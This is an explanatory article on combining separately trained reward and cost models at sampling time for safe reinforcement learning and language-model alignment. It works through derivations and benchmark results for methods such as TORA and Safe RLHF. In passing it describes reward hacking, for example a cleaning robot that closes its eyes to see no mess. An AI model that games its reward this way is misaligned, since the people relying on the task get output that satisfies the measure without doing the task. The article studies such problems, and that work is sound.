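# Combining separately trained reward and cost models at sampling time

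## What are reward and cost models, and why keep them separate until sampling?

Many automated systems have to do a task well while keeping some measure of harm under a limit. Engineers usually train one model on both aims. They can instead train one model on the task and another on the harm, and combine the two only when the system generates a plan, an action or a piece of text. This step is called sampling because the system draws one output at random from the many it could produce.

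A delivery robot can take three routes across a warehouse. The fast route crosses the loading bay, where forklifts pass, and earns 10 points for speed with 8 points of risk. The middle route cuts a corner of the bay and has 7 points for speed and 3 of risk, while the slow route follows the wall and has 3 and 0. The points for speed are the reward, and the points of risk are the cost. A reward model is trained only on how well an output does the task, and a cost model only on how much safety cost an output incurs. Either model may score outputs or generate them. The cost limit is the largest total cost that an output, or the average output, may incur. If every trip has to stay within a limit of 4, the robot should take the middle route, but under a limit of 2 it can only take the slow one. No route has both higher reward and lower cost than another, so all three lie on the trade-off curve,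 the set of results in which reward cannot rise without cost rising too. A fourth route with reward 6 and cost 5 would lie off the curve, because the middle route is both faster and safer.

The usual mathematical form of the problem is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states (where the robot is), actions, and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, together with a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$. The constrained version adds a cost $c(s,a)$. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Trade Off Safety*, write $V_r^\pi$ for the expected total reward under the policy, with later steps discounted, and $V_c^\pi$ for the expected total cost. The task is then

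$$\max_\pi V_r^\pi \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c^\pi \le l,$$

where $l$ is the cost limit.

A limit on expected cost applies to the average, so a policy can meet it and still exceed the limit on some runs. A robot that takes the fast route one day in five and the middling route otherwise has an average cost of 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 3 = 4 and an average reward of 7.6, compared with 7 for the middling route alone. It meets an average limit of 4, even though its cost is 8 on the days it takes the fast route. Guo and colleagues call this a soft constraint, whereas a hard constraint forbids violations at every step. The standard test is also soft. Researchers who use DSRL, a benchmark of recorded robot and driving data, divide a policy's cost by the limit and count the policy as safe if the average over evaluation episodes is at most 1. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation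 and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) follows that protocol, with limits of 10 or 5 depending on the group of tasks, and warns that the results are not evidence of safety in each state.

### Training one model on both aims

Joint training means training one model on reward and cost together, with the trade-off either fixed or supplied as an input during training. The textbook method replaces the constraint with a price:

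$$\max_\pi \; V_r^\pi - \lambda\,(V_c^\pi - l), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ is the amount of reward that one unit of cost cancels. In the warehouse, the fast route scores best when $\lambda$ is below 0.6, the middling one when it is between 0.6 and about 1.33, and the slow one when it is higher. The right value isn't known beforehand, so the algorithm searches for it while the policy trains. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) uses the rule $\lambda \leftarrow \max(0, \lambda + \alpha_\lambda (C_{\text{ep}} - b))$, where $C_{\text{ep}}$ is the cost of an episode, $b$ is the limit and $\alpha_\lambda$ is a step size. With a limit of 10 and a step size of 0.01, an episode with a cost of 25 raises $\lambda$ by 0.15. An episode under the limit lowers $\lambda$, though never below zero. By the end of training, the policy has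 adapted to one limit.

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied the scheme to language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model using scores from another model, which is trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. A single choice per pair mixes helpfulness with safety, and the more helpful answer to a request for criminal advice may well be the more dangerous one. Dai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rank each pair once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and to mark each answer as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm. Agreement between annotators was 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% when they gave one overall ranking. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and safety marks. The cost model was trained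 to give harmful answers positive scores and harmless answers negative scores.

Their ideal constraint was a cost of zero or less for every answer to every prompt. Reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to guarantee that, so they settled for a limit on the average, and alternated between updating the language model and updating the multiplier. After three rounds, starting from the Alpaca-7B model, the share of harmful answers on their evaluation prompts had fallen from 53.08% to 2.45%. Some of the credit presumably belongs to the fresh attack prompts that researchers added from the second round on, so this drop does not isolate what the multiplier did. Their comparison with fixed weights is more telling on that point. They tried seven constant prices on cost between 0.01 and 100. The extreme values sacrificed one aim to the other, and the moderate values of 1 and 2 still did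 worse than the moving multiplier, with GPT-4 as the judge. (These were constants in a training objective, so the result does not carry over directly to weights that a user sets at sampling time.)

Safe RLHF already has separate reward and cost models, but it uses them only during training, to produce one language model with a fixed trade-off between reward and cost. Its successors mostly keep that structure. For example, *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the same alternating update to models that handle images as well as text.

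### Recorded data and diffusion models

Much of the work on combining models comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded states, actions, rewards and costs and cannot try anything out. This suits settings where trial and error would be dangerous or expensive. But the agent can badly overestimate an action that is missing from the records, and it cannot correct the mistake by trying the action. Offline methods therefore keep the new policy close to the behaviour in the data, so the policy depends on the quality of that behaviour. *OASIS* (Yao, Cen and colleagues, 2024) calls a dataset "tempting" if it comes from policies that get more reward than the best safe policy could. A policy that stays close to such data will be unsafe.

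Diffusion models imitate complicated data well, which makes them attractive here. Training begins by spoiling the data. Take a recorded trajectory $\tau_0$, a list of successive states, and blend it with random noise $\epsilon$ in small steps until nothing recognisable remains. After $t$ steps the result is

$$\tau_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,\tau_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

with $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinking from nearly 1 towards 0. A neural network $\epsilon_\theta(\tau_t, t)$ learns to predict the noise in the spoiled trajectory. Generation runs the other way. The sampler starts from pure noise, removes a little of the predicted noise, and repeats until a clean trajectory is left. Where the trajectory contains only states, a further network (an inverse dynamics model) works out which action leads from each state to the next.

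The predicted noise equals the score, $\nabla_{\tau_t} \log p(\tau_t)$, up to a negative scale factor. The score is the gradient of the log-probability, so it points in the direction in which a small change to the noisy trajectory would raise its probability fastest. This makes it possible to combine models, because a diffusion model provides a score at every noise level, and a programmer can add scores from different models or adjust one with a signal from another source.

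Guidance means changing each generation step with a signal from another model or from a condition. *MODULI* (Yuan, Zheng et al., 2024) describes the two main techniques. In classifier guidance, a separate network estimates how likely the noisy trajectory is to have a desired property, and the gradient of that estimate shifts the generation step. Classifier-free guidance needs no separate network because the generator learns to predict noise both with a condition $c$ and without one. The sampler combines the two predictions as $w\,\epsilon_\theta(\tau_t,t,c) + (1-w)\,\epsilon_\theta(\tau_t,t)$, where a larger $w$ strengthens the condition's effect.

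Conditioning makes joint training more flexible by making the trade-off an input. OASIS conditions a diffusion model on a target cost and a target reward, and uses it to generate training data rather than to control the robot. Yao and colleagues set the target cost from the cost limit, generate short trajectories, label them with learned reward and cost models, and then train an ordinary safe policy on the result. On six robot tasks with tempting data and a cost limit of 20, these policies always stayed below the limit, whereas the same learning algorithm trained on the raw data exceeded it on all six, with costs about 2 to 5 times the limit. The OASIS policies were sometimes too cautious, with a normalised reward of only 0.13 on one drone task. Changing the limit also requires generating new data and retraining the policy, because the synthetic data depends on the limit.

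MODULI comes closer to letting the user adjust the trade-off directly. Its diffusion planner takes a target return and a vector of preference weights (so much for speed, so much for saving energy), and the user supplies the weights at run time. Yuan and colleagues found that when the training data do not cover those weights, the planner tends to produce the trajectory for the nearest weights they do cover. They therefore added a network, the "slider", which learns how the predicted noise changes with the weights and pushes the planner further in that direction. They tested MODULI on data with a gap in the middle of the preference range and on data with both ends missing, and measured how far the results at unseen weights fell short of the predicted best. For a simulated hopping robot with two objectives, the shortfall across the gap was 0.22 (in thousands), against 1.10 for the best rival.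 Beyond the ends it was 2.42, against the rival's 1.37. MODULI did better than that rival on the other two-objective robots in both settings, so the hopper's result beyond the ends is an exception, but it suggests that extrapolating a preference is harder than interpolating one.

### What separation buys, and what it gives up

*TORA* (Li, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for mixing single-objective planners at run time, argues for keeping the objectives separate. Preferences and limits change after training, and adding an objective to a jointly trained agent requires retraining it. Few people can state exact numerical weights in advance, let alone label old behaviour with them.

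Changing limits are a good reason to avoid a policy trained with one multiplier, but a much weaker reason to avoid a conditioned one. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes policies that take a target return and a target cost as inputs, so one policy can serve several limits if the data cover the requested combination well enough. Weights are still hard to choose at sampling time, but the person choosing them can try a few settings and look at the results before committing to one. New objectives are the strongest of the three reasons. If the warehouse introduces a noise rule next year, a planner conditioned on speed and risk will have no input for noise, whereas a modular system can add a noise model without changing the rest.

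Li and colleagues also present their approach as following a recommendation in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early survey of practical safety research. This is a generous reading. The survey suggests combining several rewards, such as by averaging them or taking the minimum, to defend against reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward in ways its designers never intended (a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might close its eyes). These rewards are different implementations or proxies of the same goal, rather than a task and a safety limit. The survey also cautions that some bad behaviour may score well on all the rewards at once. It therefore supports using more than one signal, but it does not discuss when to combine them or mention weights set at sampling time.

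The argument for joint training is that the model learns from cases where reward and cost conflict. At each update, Guo and colleagues compute one direction of change for the reward objective and one for the cost objective. If the angle between them is below 90 degrees, they average the two. If it is larger, the objectives conflict, and they first remove from each direction its component along the other. Models trained separately never get this correction. A planner rewarded only for speed isn't trained to recognise which fast manoeuvres are also safe, and it may give a moderately fast route very little probability because the fastest route always scored higher.

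Recent joint methods are also strong baselines. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Diffusion Policies* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) trains a diffusion policy together with estimators of future reward and future cost. Its objective penalises only the predicted cost above the limit, and it uses the larger of two cost estimates so that it errs towards overestimating cost. Average cost stayed below the limit on all 12 DSRL tasks reported, while plain imitation of the same data exceeded it on nine. The policy earned the highest reward of any safe method on six of the 12. Joint training does not guarantee that a policy will meet the limit, however. *DexDICE* (2026), which learns one policy from a few high-performing demonstrations, a few safe ones and the full dataset, met the limit on 31 of 38 tasks in a revised version of the benchmark.

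### Two ways to combine separate models

One design combines generators fine-tuned from the same reference model, which is trained on all the data without regard to reward or cost. Fine-tuning one copy to generate high-reward plans and another to generate low-cost plans produces two single-objective models. At every denoising step, both models predict the noise in the same partly denoised plan, and the sampler uses the weighted sum of their predictions, $w_r\,\epsilon_r + w_c\,\epsilon_c$. The user sets the composition weights $w_r$ and $w_c$ at sampling time and can change them for the next plan.

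The other design keeps a single generator and steers it with a reward model and a cost model, which only score plans. The gradients of these scores shift each denoising step towards higher predicted reward and, with a strength $\lambda$, away from higher predicted cost, much as in classifier guidance. The idea also applies to text. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model frozen and trades off reward against cost during decoding.

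A scorer can be a much smaller network than a generator and can be replaced without changing the generator, but it has to score plans sensibly even when they are still mostly noise. Mixed generators can already handle noisy plans because they were trained on them. However, each new objective requires another fine-tuned generator, and the sampler has to run all of them at each step.

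## Why does a weighted combination of separate models express a trade-off?

A weighted sum of two networks' predictions expresses a trade-off if each network solves the problem of scoring well on its own objective without moving far from the reference model. The sum then describes the distribution that a single model would have learned from the weighted objectives together.

### The objective and its solution

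Let $x$ be a finished output, such as a route, and let $P_{\text{ref}}(x)$ be its probability under the reference model. Each objective $i$ has a reward $r_i(x)$ and a composition weight $w_i$. For the safety objective the reward is minus the cost, so a higher number is always better. The task is to find the distribution $P$ that solves

$$\max_P \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\Big[\sum_i w_i r_i(x)\Big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_{\text{ref}}).$$

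The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(x)}$, measures how far $P$ has moved from the reference model, and it is zero only if the two are identical. The number $\beta$ sets how large the penalty is for a given divergence. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) explains that a large $\beta$ leaves the model almost unchanged, while a small one makes reward hacking more likely and weakens abilities such as coherence.

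The solution takes a few lines. Write $r_w$ for the weighted sum of rewards. Both terms are averages over $P$, so they combine into one:

$$\mathbb{E}_P\Big[r_w - \beta\log\frac{P}{P_{\text{ref}}}\Big] = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\log\frac{P}{P_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r_w/\beta}}\Big].$$

The denominator on the right is nearly a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to one. Dividing it by its total, $Z = \sum_x P_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{r_w(x)/\beta}$, gives a proper distribution:

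$$P^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,P_{\text{ref}}(x)\,\exp\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i w_i r_i(x)\Big).$$

In terms of $P^*$, the objective equals $\beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $P$, and a KL divergence is never negative, so $P = P^*$ maximizes the objective. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a widely used way of fine-tuning on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, derives the solution this way, and *Composing and Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors* (2026) states the identity in one line. $P^*$ shifts the reference model's probabilities toward outputs with higher weighted reward. If two outputs are equally likely under the reference model and one has a weighted reward higher by $\beta$, that output is $e \approx 2.7$ times as likely as the other under $P^*$.

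Now suppose that each single-objective model has solved the same problem for its own reward alone, so that $P_i \propto P_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r_i/\beta}$. Rearranged, this says that $e^{r_i/\beta}$ is proportional to $P_i/P_{\text{ref}}$. The reward is therefore recoverable, up to a constant, from how much fine-tuning raised or lowered each output's probability. Substituting these ratios into $P^*$ gives

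$$P^*(x) \;\propto\; P_{\text{ref}}(x)^{\,1-\sum_i w_i}\,\prod_i P_i(x)^{w_i},$$

which Liu and colleagues derive in an appendix for language models. If the weights sum to one, the reference model drops out and $P^*$ is the weighted geometric mean of the single-objective models. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and taking the gradient removes the normalising constant:

$$\nabla_x \log P^*(x) = \sum_i w_i\,\nabla_x\log P_i(x).$$

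Li and colleagues base their planner on this last equation. The user needs neither the reward function nor the cost function at sampling time, because the fine-tuned models already contain them.

The geometric mean follows from the KL penalty used in fine-tuning. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) covers a wider family of penalties and shows that the rule for averaging the models changes with the penalty. If the models were fine-tuned with a different penalty, their geometric mean won't produce the trade-off that the weights specify.

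### Three routes

This example uses three routes again, with smaller numbers to keep the arithmetic short. The fast route has a reward of 2 and a cost of 2, the middle route 1.5 and 0.5, and the slow route 0 and 0. The reference model assigns each route a probability of one third, and $\beta$ is 1.

The reward model gives the fast, middle and slow routes probabilities proportional to $e^{2}$, $e^{1.5}$ and $e^{0}$, which come to 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08. The cost model gives them probabilities proportional to $e^{-2}$, $e^{-0.5}$ and $e^{0}$, which come to 0.08, 0.35 and 0.57. With equal weights, the combined exponents are $0.5\times2-0.5\times2=0$ for the fast route, $0.5\times1.5-0.5\times0.5=0.5$ for the middle one and 0 for the slow one.

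| Weight on reward | Weight on cost | Fast | Middle | Slow | Expected reward | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 1.67 | 1.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 1.23 | 0.77 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.33 |

Neither model ranks the middle route first, but it becomes the most likely choice when the two are weighted equally. Each model gives it a probability of 0.35, whereas the fast and slow routes each get a very low probability from one of the models. This partly answers the worry that a model trained only for speed never learns which fast routes are also safe. The speed model doesn't need that information if it gives the compromise enough probability for the combination with the other model to favour it.

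Moving weight from reward to cost lowers both expected reward and expected cost, so the weights do trade one for the other. But the trade-off is the best available only among distributions at least as close to the reference model. If another distribution with the same or lower KL divergence had more reward and no more cost, it would score higher on the objective than $P^*$, which is impossible because $P^*$ maximizes that objective. A distribution further from the reference model can do better on both reward and cost. For example, a robot that always takes the middle route gets a reward of 1.5 at a cost of 0.5, compared with 1.23 and 0.77 under equal weights. The KL penalty rules this out because it lowers the score of a distribution that puts all its probability on one route. The penalty seems wasteful when the rewards and costs are exact, as they are here, but much less so when they are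 estimates from recorded data that become unreliable away from those data.

### What a weight changes

With weight $w$ on reward and $1-w$ on cost, the exponent can be rewritten, for any $w$ above zero, as

$$\frac{wR-(1-w)C}{\beta} = \frac{R-\frac{1-w}{w}\,C}{\beta/w},$$

where $R$ and $C$ are the reward and cost of the output. The numerator on the right is reward minus a price times cost, as in the Lagrangian method, with the price $\lambda = (1-w)/w$. The denominator $\beta/w$ acts as a temperature: the higher it is, the less the reward and the cost matter and the closer the distribution stays to the reference model.

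Changing the weights changes both the penalty per unit of cost and the temperature. Equal weights give a penalty of 1 and a temperature of 2, while weights of 0.2 on reward and 0.8 on cost give a penalty of 4 and a temperature of 5. Between these settings, the effect of a unit of reward falls from 0.5 to 0.2, but the effect of a unit of cost rises only from 0.5 to 0.8 and can never exceed $1/\beta$, which is 1 here. Because of this limit, the fast route keeps about 8% even with all the weight on cost. At that setting it samples from the cost model itself, which is only a tilted copy of the reference.

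The 8% also depends on a reference model that gives each route the same probability. If 80% of the recorded trips had taken the fast route and 10% had taken each of the others, the robot would still take the fast route 40% of the time with all the weight on cost. This is why the high-reward, unsafe records that Yao and colleagues call "tempting" are hard to handle.

A cost multiplier of 4 would be far stricter at the original temperature of 1. Starting from equally likely routes, it leaves the fast one with about 0.15%, compared with 14% for the same multiplier at temperature 5. A comparison between a jointly trained policy and a weighted combination at "the same trade-off" therefore has to match the temperature as well as the multiplier. The separate models can reproduce the strict version only with a weight of 1 on reward and 4 on cost. These weights sum to 5, so the reference model needs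 an exponent of −4 to keep its probabilities from being counted five times.

Liu and colleagues study this kind of extrapolation with a single objective. They show that a weight of $a$ on the fine-tuned model and $1-a$ on the reference model gives the distribution that training with $\beta/a$ would have given. When asked how to make a fake credit card, their chat model gave instructions at $a=0$ and advised against it at $a=1$. At $a=10$ it still objected, but the text started to become incoherent. On a summarisation task, they also compared the combination with models retrained at each strength. The results were close for small $a$, but the gap widened as $a$ rose above 1. *DeRaDiff* (2026), which applies the method to image diffusion models, likewise reports the most stable and best results with $a$ between 0 and 1.

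Accuracy is likely to fall somewhat outside that range. If a model's log-probability for an output is wrong, the combination multiplies the error by that model's weight. When the weights are between 0 and 1 and sum to one, the total error can't be larger than the worst single error, but with weights of 1, 4 and −4 it can be nine times as large. Under the theory, a user can make the combination stricter by raising the weights, but this also makes it more sensitive to training mistakes.

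### Products, mixtures and negation

Researchers have long combined energy-based models in this way. An energy is a number assigned to an output, $E(x) = -\log P(x)$ plus any constant, so a lower energy means a higher probability. Multiplying distributions adds their energies, and a composition weight scales one energy before the addition. The two designs for separate models, mixing generators and steering one generator with scorers, therefore have the same kind of target. A cost scorer adds $\lambda C/\beta$ to the energy, and a cost generator adds its own energy, which includes the cost.

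Du, Durkan and colleagues (2023), in *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle*, describe three ways to compose diffusion models and trace each to earlier work. The product, $\prod_i P_i$, goes back to Geoffrey Hinton's products of experts (2002), in which several weak models each captured some feature of the data. The mixture, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i P_i$, goes back to the mixtures of experts of Jacobs and colleagues (1991). Negation, $P_0/P_1^{\alpha}$, favours outputs that are likely under $P_0$ and unlikely under $P_1$, and comes from Du and colleagues' 2020 work on energy-based models. *From Global to Factor-Wise Expert Composition in Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a product as AND and a mixture as OR, because a product favours outputs that are likely under every model and a mixture favours outputs that are likely under at least one.

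For safety, people usually want AND. An equal mixture of the reward and cost models above gives the three routes 0.33, 0.35 and 0.33, with an expected reward of 1.17 and an expected cost of 0.83. The equally weighted product does better on both, and the difference grows as the cost model becomes stricter. The reward model alone gives the fast route 0.57, so the mixture can't give it less than 0.29, even if the cost model gives it zero. In a product, a probability near zero from the cost model pulls the combined probability towards zero. However, a cost model fine-tuned with a KL penalty never gives exactly zero to anything with nonzero probability under the reference model, so it can make a route very unlikely but can't rule it out.

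In *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?*, Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026) show a drawback of AND. They trained five image models on a dataset with ten classes, leaving two classes out of each model's training data. Choosing one of the five at random before generating each image, which samples from the mixture exactly, gave a distance of 5.86 from the real images on a standard measure (lower is better). Averaging the five scores at each step gave 7.13. They suggest that averaging may concentrate on images that all the models cover and lose the rest. That would be a defect when the goal is variety, but it is close to what a safety model is for.

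Choosing a model at random is also the practical way to sample from a mixture of diffusion models. Combining the models during generation would require their probabilities, as Du and colleagues point out, but an ordinary diffusion model provides only scores.

A plain product isn't the optimal combination either. Adding the two scores with weights of 1 and 1 gives $P_r P_c \propto P_{\text{ref}}^2\,e^{(R-C)/\beta}$, which counts the reference model twice. This is harmless when the routes start out equally likely. But when 80% of trips in the data took the fast route, the plain product chooses that route 95% of the time, whereas the optimum for the same rewards and costs chooses it 68% of the time. Dividing once by the reference model corrects the error, as does using weights that sum to one, though at a higher temperature. Razafindralambo and colleagues note that the mean of the scores corresponds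 to the geometric mean of the distributions and the sum to their plain product, so code that adds the scores targets a different distribution from code that averages them.

A negative weight is useful when examples of harm are easier to collect than examples of safety. Suppose a model of harmful outputs has learned $P_{\text{bad}} \propto P_{\text{ref}}\,e^{C/\beta}$. Giving it a weight of $-\alpha$ and the reference model a weight of $1+\alpha$ produces $P_{\text{ref}}\,e^{-\alpha C/\beta}$, the same as putting weight $\alpha$ on a cost model. Shi and colleagues allow negative weights for purposes like this, provided that the weights sum to one. *Selecting Stable Sampling Dynamics for Compositional Diffusion* (2026) requires only that the exponents have a positive sum. In diffusion, the sum must be positive because multiplying the models' starting noise distributions, each raised to its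 exponent, gives a Gaussian with variance one over that sum.

The equivalence depends on the harm model having learned cost, rather than just what past accidents looked like. A model trained on forklift collisions will give a low probability to both safe trips and falls down the stairs, so dividing by it makes both more likely. A cost model trained on safe examples has gaps too, but multiplying by it usually makes outputs missing from its training data less likely.

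### What the result assumes

The derivation needs all the models to start from the same reference model. If the reward model started from $A$ and the cost model from $B$, the weighted product would still solve a sensible problem, but with the geometric mean $A^{w}B^{1-w}$ as its reference. Changing the weight would then change the baseline behaviour along with the trade-off. Shi and colleagues combine language models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, which can't share a starting point, so such combinations may work in practice even though the derivation doesn't cover them.

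A difference in $\beta$ is easier to repair. If the cost model was trained with $\beta=2$ and the reward model with $\beta=1$, equal weights count a unit of cost half as much as a unit of reward. Doubling the cost model's weight relative to the reward model's restores the intended one-to-one trade-off. A difference in units can be repaired the same way. A cost measured in cents instead of euros is a hundred times larger, so fine-tuning on it at the same $\beta$ produces a model that avoids cost much more strongly. Whether equal weights give reward and cost equal importance therefore depends on how both are scaled.

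Good training is the hardest assumption to verify. In *Diffusion Blend*, Cheng, Doudi and colleagues (2025) tested the idea under favourable conditions. They fine-tuned one copy of the image generator Stable Diffusion to match its text prompts and another to produce attractive pictures, using 25 training prompts because fine-tuning converged reliably at that scale. They then compared the combined models with a model retrained for each weighting. On 1,000 test prompts with equal weights, the combination scored 0.27 for matching the prompt and 0.21 for attractiveness. The retrained model scored 0.34 and 0.14, which gives the same weighted total. With a weight of 0.2 on matching, both scored 0.38 for attractiveness, but the combination scored 0.05 for matching and the retrained model 0.24.

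This is decent evidence that the combination can approach joint training on a weighted reward, though the retrained models were an imperfect baseline. The one retrained with a weight of 0.8 on matching scored slightly higher on matching than the one trained only on matching (0.43 against 0.41). The comparison also included a shortcut that takes less computation, averaging the two networks' parameters instead of their predictions. At equal weights it scored only −0.12 and −0.04, not far above the original generator's −0.22 and −0.14. Shi and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that averaging parameters may fail because, under the KL penalty, no average is guaranteed to produce the optimal model.

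Everything above applies to finished outputs. A diffusion sampler also needs scores for partially noised ones, and there the weighted sum of the models' scores is generally not the score of the noised target. Razafindralambo and colleagues prove this with simple Gaussian distributions.

Planning adds a complication because a trajectory records both what the robot did and what happened to it. Li and colleagues restrict their optimum to trajectories that the environment allows, but they note that there may be no policy that produces it under the environment's real probabilities. Suppose that one in ten crossings of the loading bay meets a forklift, at a cost of 3, and the others cost nothing. A cost model with $\beta=1$ multiplies the probability of the bad crossings by $e^{-3}$, so forklifts appear in only about 0.6% of planned crossings. A robot following such a plan will still meet one 10%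 of the time. The distortion is small in a nearly deterministic simulator, but Li and colleagues list highly random environments as a limitation of their method.

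## Can planners trained for one objective each be mixed at run time?

Li and colleagues test the theory directly with TORA, which adds the noise predictions of single-objective planners. Their experiments measure both safety cost and reward.

### From one dataset to several planners

Li and colleagues first train the reference model, a diffusion planner that generates future states spaced a fixed number of time steps apart. They train the inverse dynamics model on the same data.

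They then make one copy of the reference model per objective and fine-tune each copy with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). The pairs of preferred and rejected examples come from the dataset itself. The researchers cut short pieces out of different trajectories, pair them at random and compare their recorded totals. For the speed objective, the piece with the higher average speed wins. Each pair carries one label per objective, so the same pairs can train every copy. If $\tau^+$ is the winner and $\tau^-$ the loser, the loss is

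$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(\tau^+)}{p_{\text{ref}}(\tau^+)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(\tau^-)}{p_{\text{ref}}(\tau^-)}\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. The loss falls when fine-tuning raises the winner's probability, relative to the reference model, by more than the loser's. (A diffusion model doesn't provide these probabilities directly. The diffusion version of DPO, by Wallace and colleagues, estimates the difference from how well each network removes noise from the two pieces.)

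The labels record which piece did better but not by how much. A plan with a cost of 3 gets the same label against a plan with a cost of 4 as against one with a cost of 40. The cost planner therefore learns a ranking, and the distance it puts between two plans depends on how often each wins across the random pairs. This weakens the link to the theory, in which a composition weight sets how much each unit of cost counts. In TORA, the weight applies to a score implied by the ranking, and nobody knows in advance how that score relates to actual cost.

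At run time, each denoising step removes a portion of the weighted sum of the planners' predictions:

$$x_{t-1} = x_t - \eta_t \sum_i w_i\,\epsilon_i(x_t,t),$$

with a step size $\eta_t$ from the noise schedule. Suppose the reward planner predicts noise of 0.8 in one coordinate of the robot's position and the cost planner predicts 0.2. With weights of 0.25 and 0.75, the sampler treats the noise as 0.35. Once the plan is clean, the inverse dynamics model supplies the actions. A user who doesn't care about an objective sets its weight to zero. The proposition that justifies the sum holds for finished plans, so its use on noisy ones is an approximation.

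### Trading speed against energy

The first tests used four robots from the MuJoCo physics simulator: Ant, HalfCheetah, Swimmer and Walker2d. Ant trades off movement along two axes, and the other three trade off speed against energy use. Li and colleagues ran each robot under 501 weightings, from all the weight on one objective to all of it on the other, and scored the results by hypervolume.

Hypervolume is the size of the region that a set of results dominates, measured from a fixed reference point. With two objectives, it is an area. Suppose one weighting scores 3 for speed and 1 for energy saving, and another scores 1 and 3. Measured from zero, they cover two rectangles of area 3 that overlap in a square of area 1, so the hypervolume is 5. Adding a compromise that scores 2 and 2 raises it to 6, while adding a result of 1 and 1 changes nothing. A high hypervolume means that the results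 score high and have few gaps between them. But it doesn't depend on which weighting produced which result, so a planner that ran fastest when the user wanted to save energy could score as well as one that followed the weights.

The table compares TORA's scores with those of MORvS, which learns to choose actions for a target return, and MODULI, the jointly trained planner that takes the weights as an input. The scores for MORvS without weights come from Li and colleagues, and those for MORvS with weights, MODULI and the policies that collected the data come from Yuan and colleagues. Scores are in millions, except for Swimmer, where they are in tens of thousands.

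| Robot | TORA | MORvS without weights | MORvS with weights | MODULI | Data-collecting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 6.21 | 5.52 | 6.36 | 6.39 | 6.32 |
| HalfCheetah | 5.71 | 4.19 | 5.78 | 5.79 | 5.79 |
| Swimmer | 3.17 | 3.19 | 3.24 | 3.24 | 3.25 |
| Walker2d | 5.16 | 5.10 | 5.14 | 5.20 | 5.21 |

Li and colleagues compare TORA with methods that see no preference weights in training, and it beats all of them except on Swimmer, where MORvS is slightly ahead. These are weak opponents, though. Giving MORvS the weights as an input lifts it from 4.19 to 5.78 on HalfCheetah, and it then beats TORA on three of the four robots. The more useful finding is how little TORA loses to MODULI without ever seeing a preference weight in training. The gap is about 3% on Ant, 2% on Swimmer and 1% on the other two. (Li and colleagues measure from zero, while Yuan and colleagues describe their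 reference point only as set by the environment, so the smallest gaps may not mean much.)

Li and colleagues suggest that TORA falls behind on Ant because MODULI was tested on weightings close or identical to those in its training data. Tests by Yuan and colleagues make this explanation doubtful. MODULI still scored 6.39 on Ant when they removed part of the preference range from the training data, and 6.36 when they removed both ends, so it stayed ahead of TORA even when many of the test weightings were missing from its training data.

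The choice of data also helped TORA. All of its multi-objective tests used the benchmark's Expert data, which come from well-trained policies with a wide range of preferences. The reference model therefore already contained good compromises, and mixing only had to make them more likely. Even so, TORA's hypervolume is lower than that of the data-collecting policies on every robot. The benchmark also has an "Amateur" set, recorded from deliberately perturbed policies, where a planner has to improve on its training data. MODULI exceeded the data-collecting policies on all six Amateur tasks, and a similar result for TORA would be much stronger evidence for mixing than its Expert scores.

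### Staying under a cost limit

The safety tests used six tasks from Bullet-Safety-Gym, in which a ball, a car or a drone has to run or circle without leaving a safe region or hitting obstacles. The scores are averages over three runs with different random seeds. As in other DSRL tests, a cost below 1 is within the limit. OASIS, the jointly conditioned method of Yao and colleagues, is the most relevant method for comparison.

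| Task | TORA reward | TORA cost | OASIS reward | OASIS cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallRun | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.28 | 0.79 |
| CarRun | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.02 |
| DroneRun | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.79 |
| BallCircle | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| CarCircle | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| DroneCircle | 0.16 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.25 |

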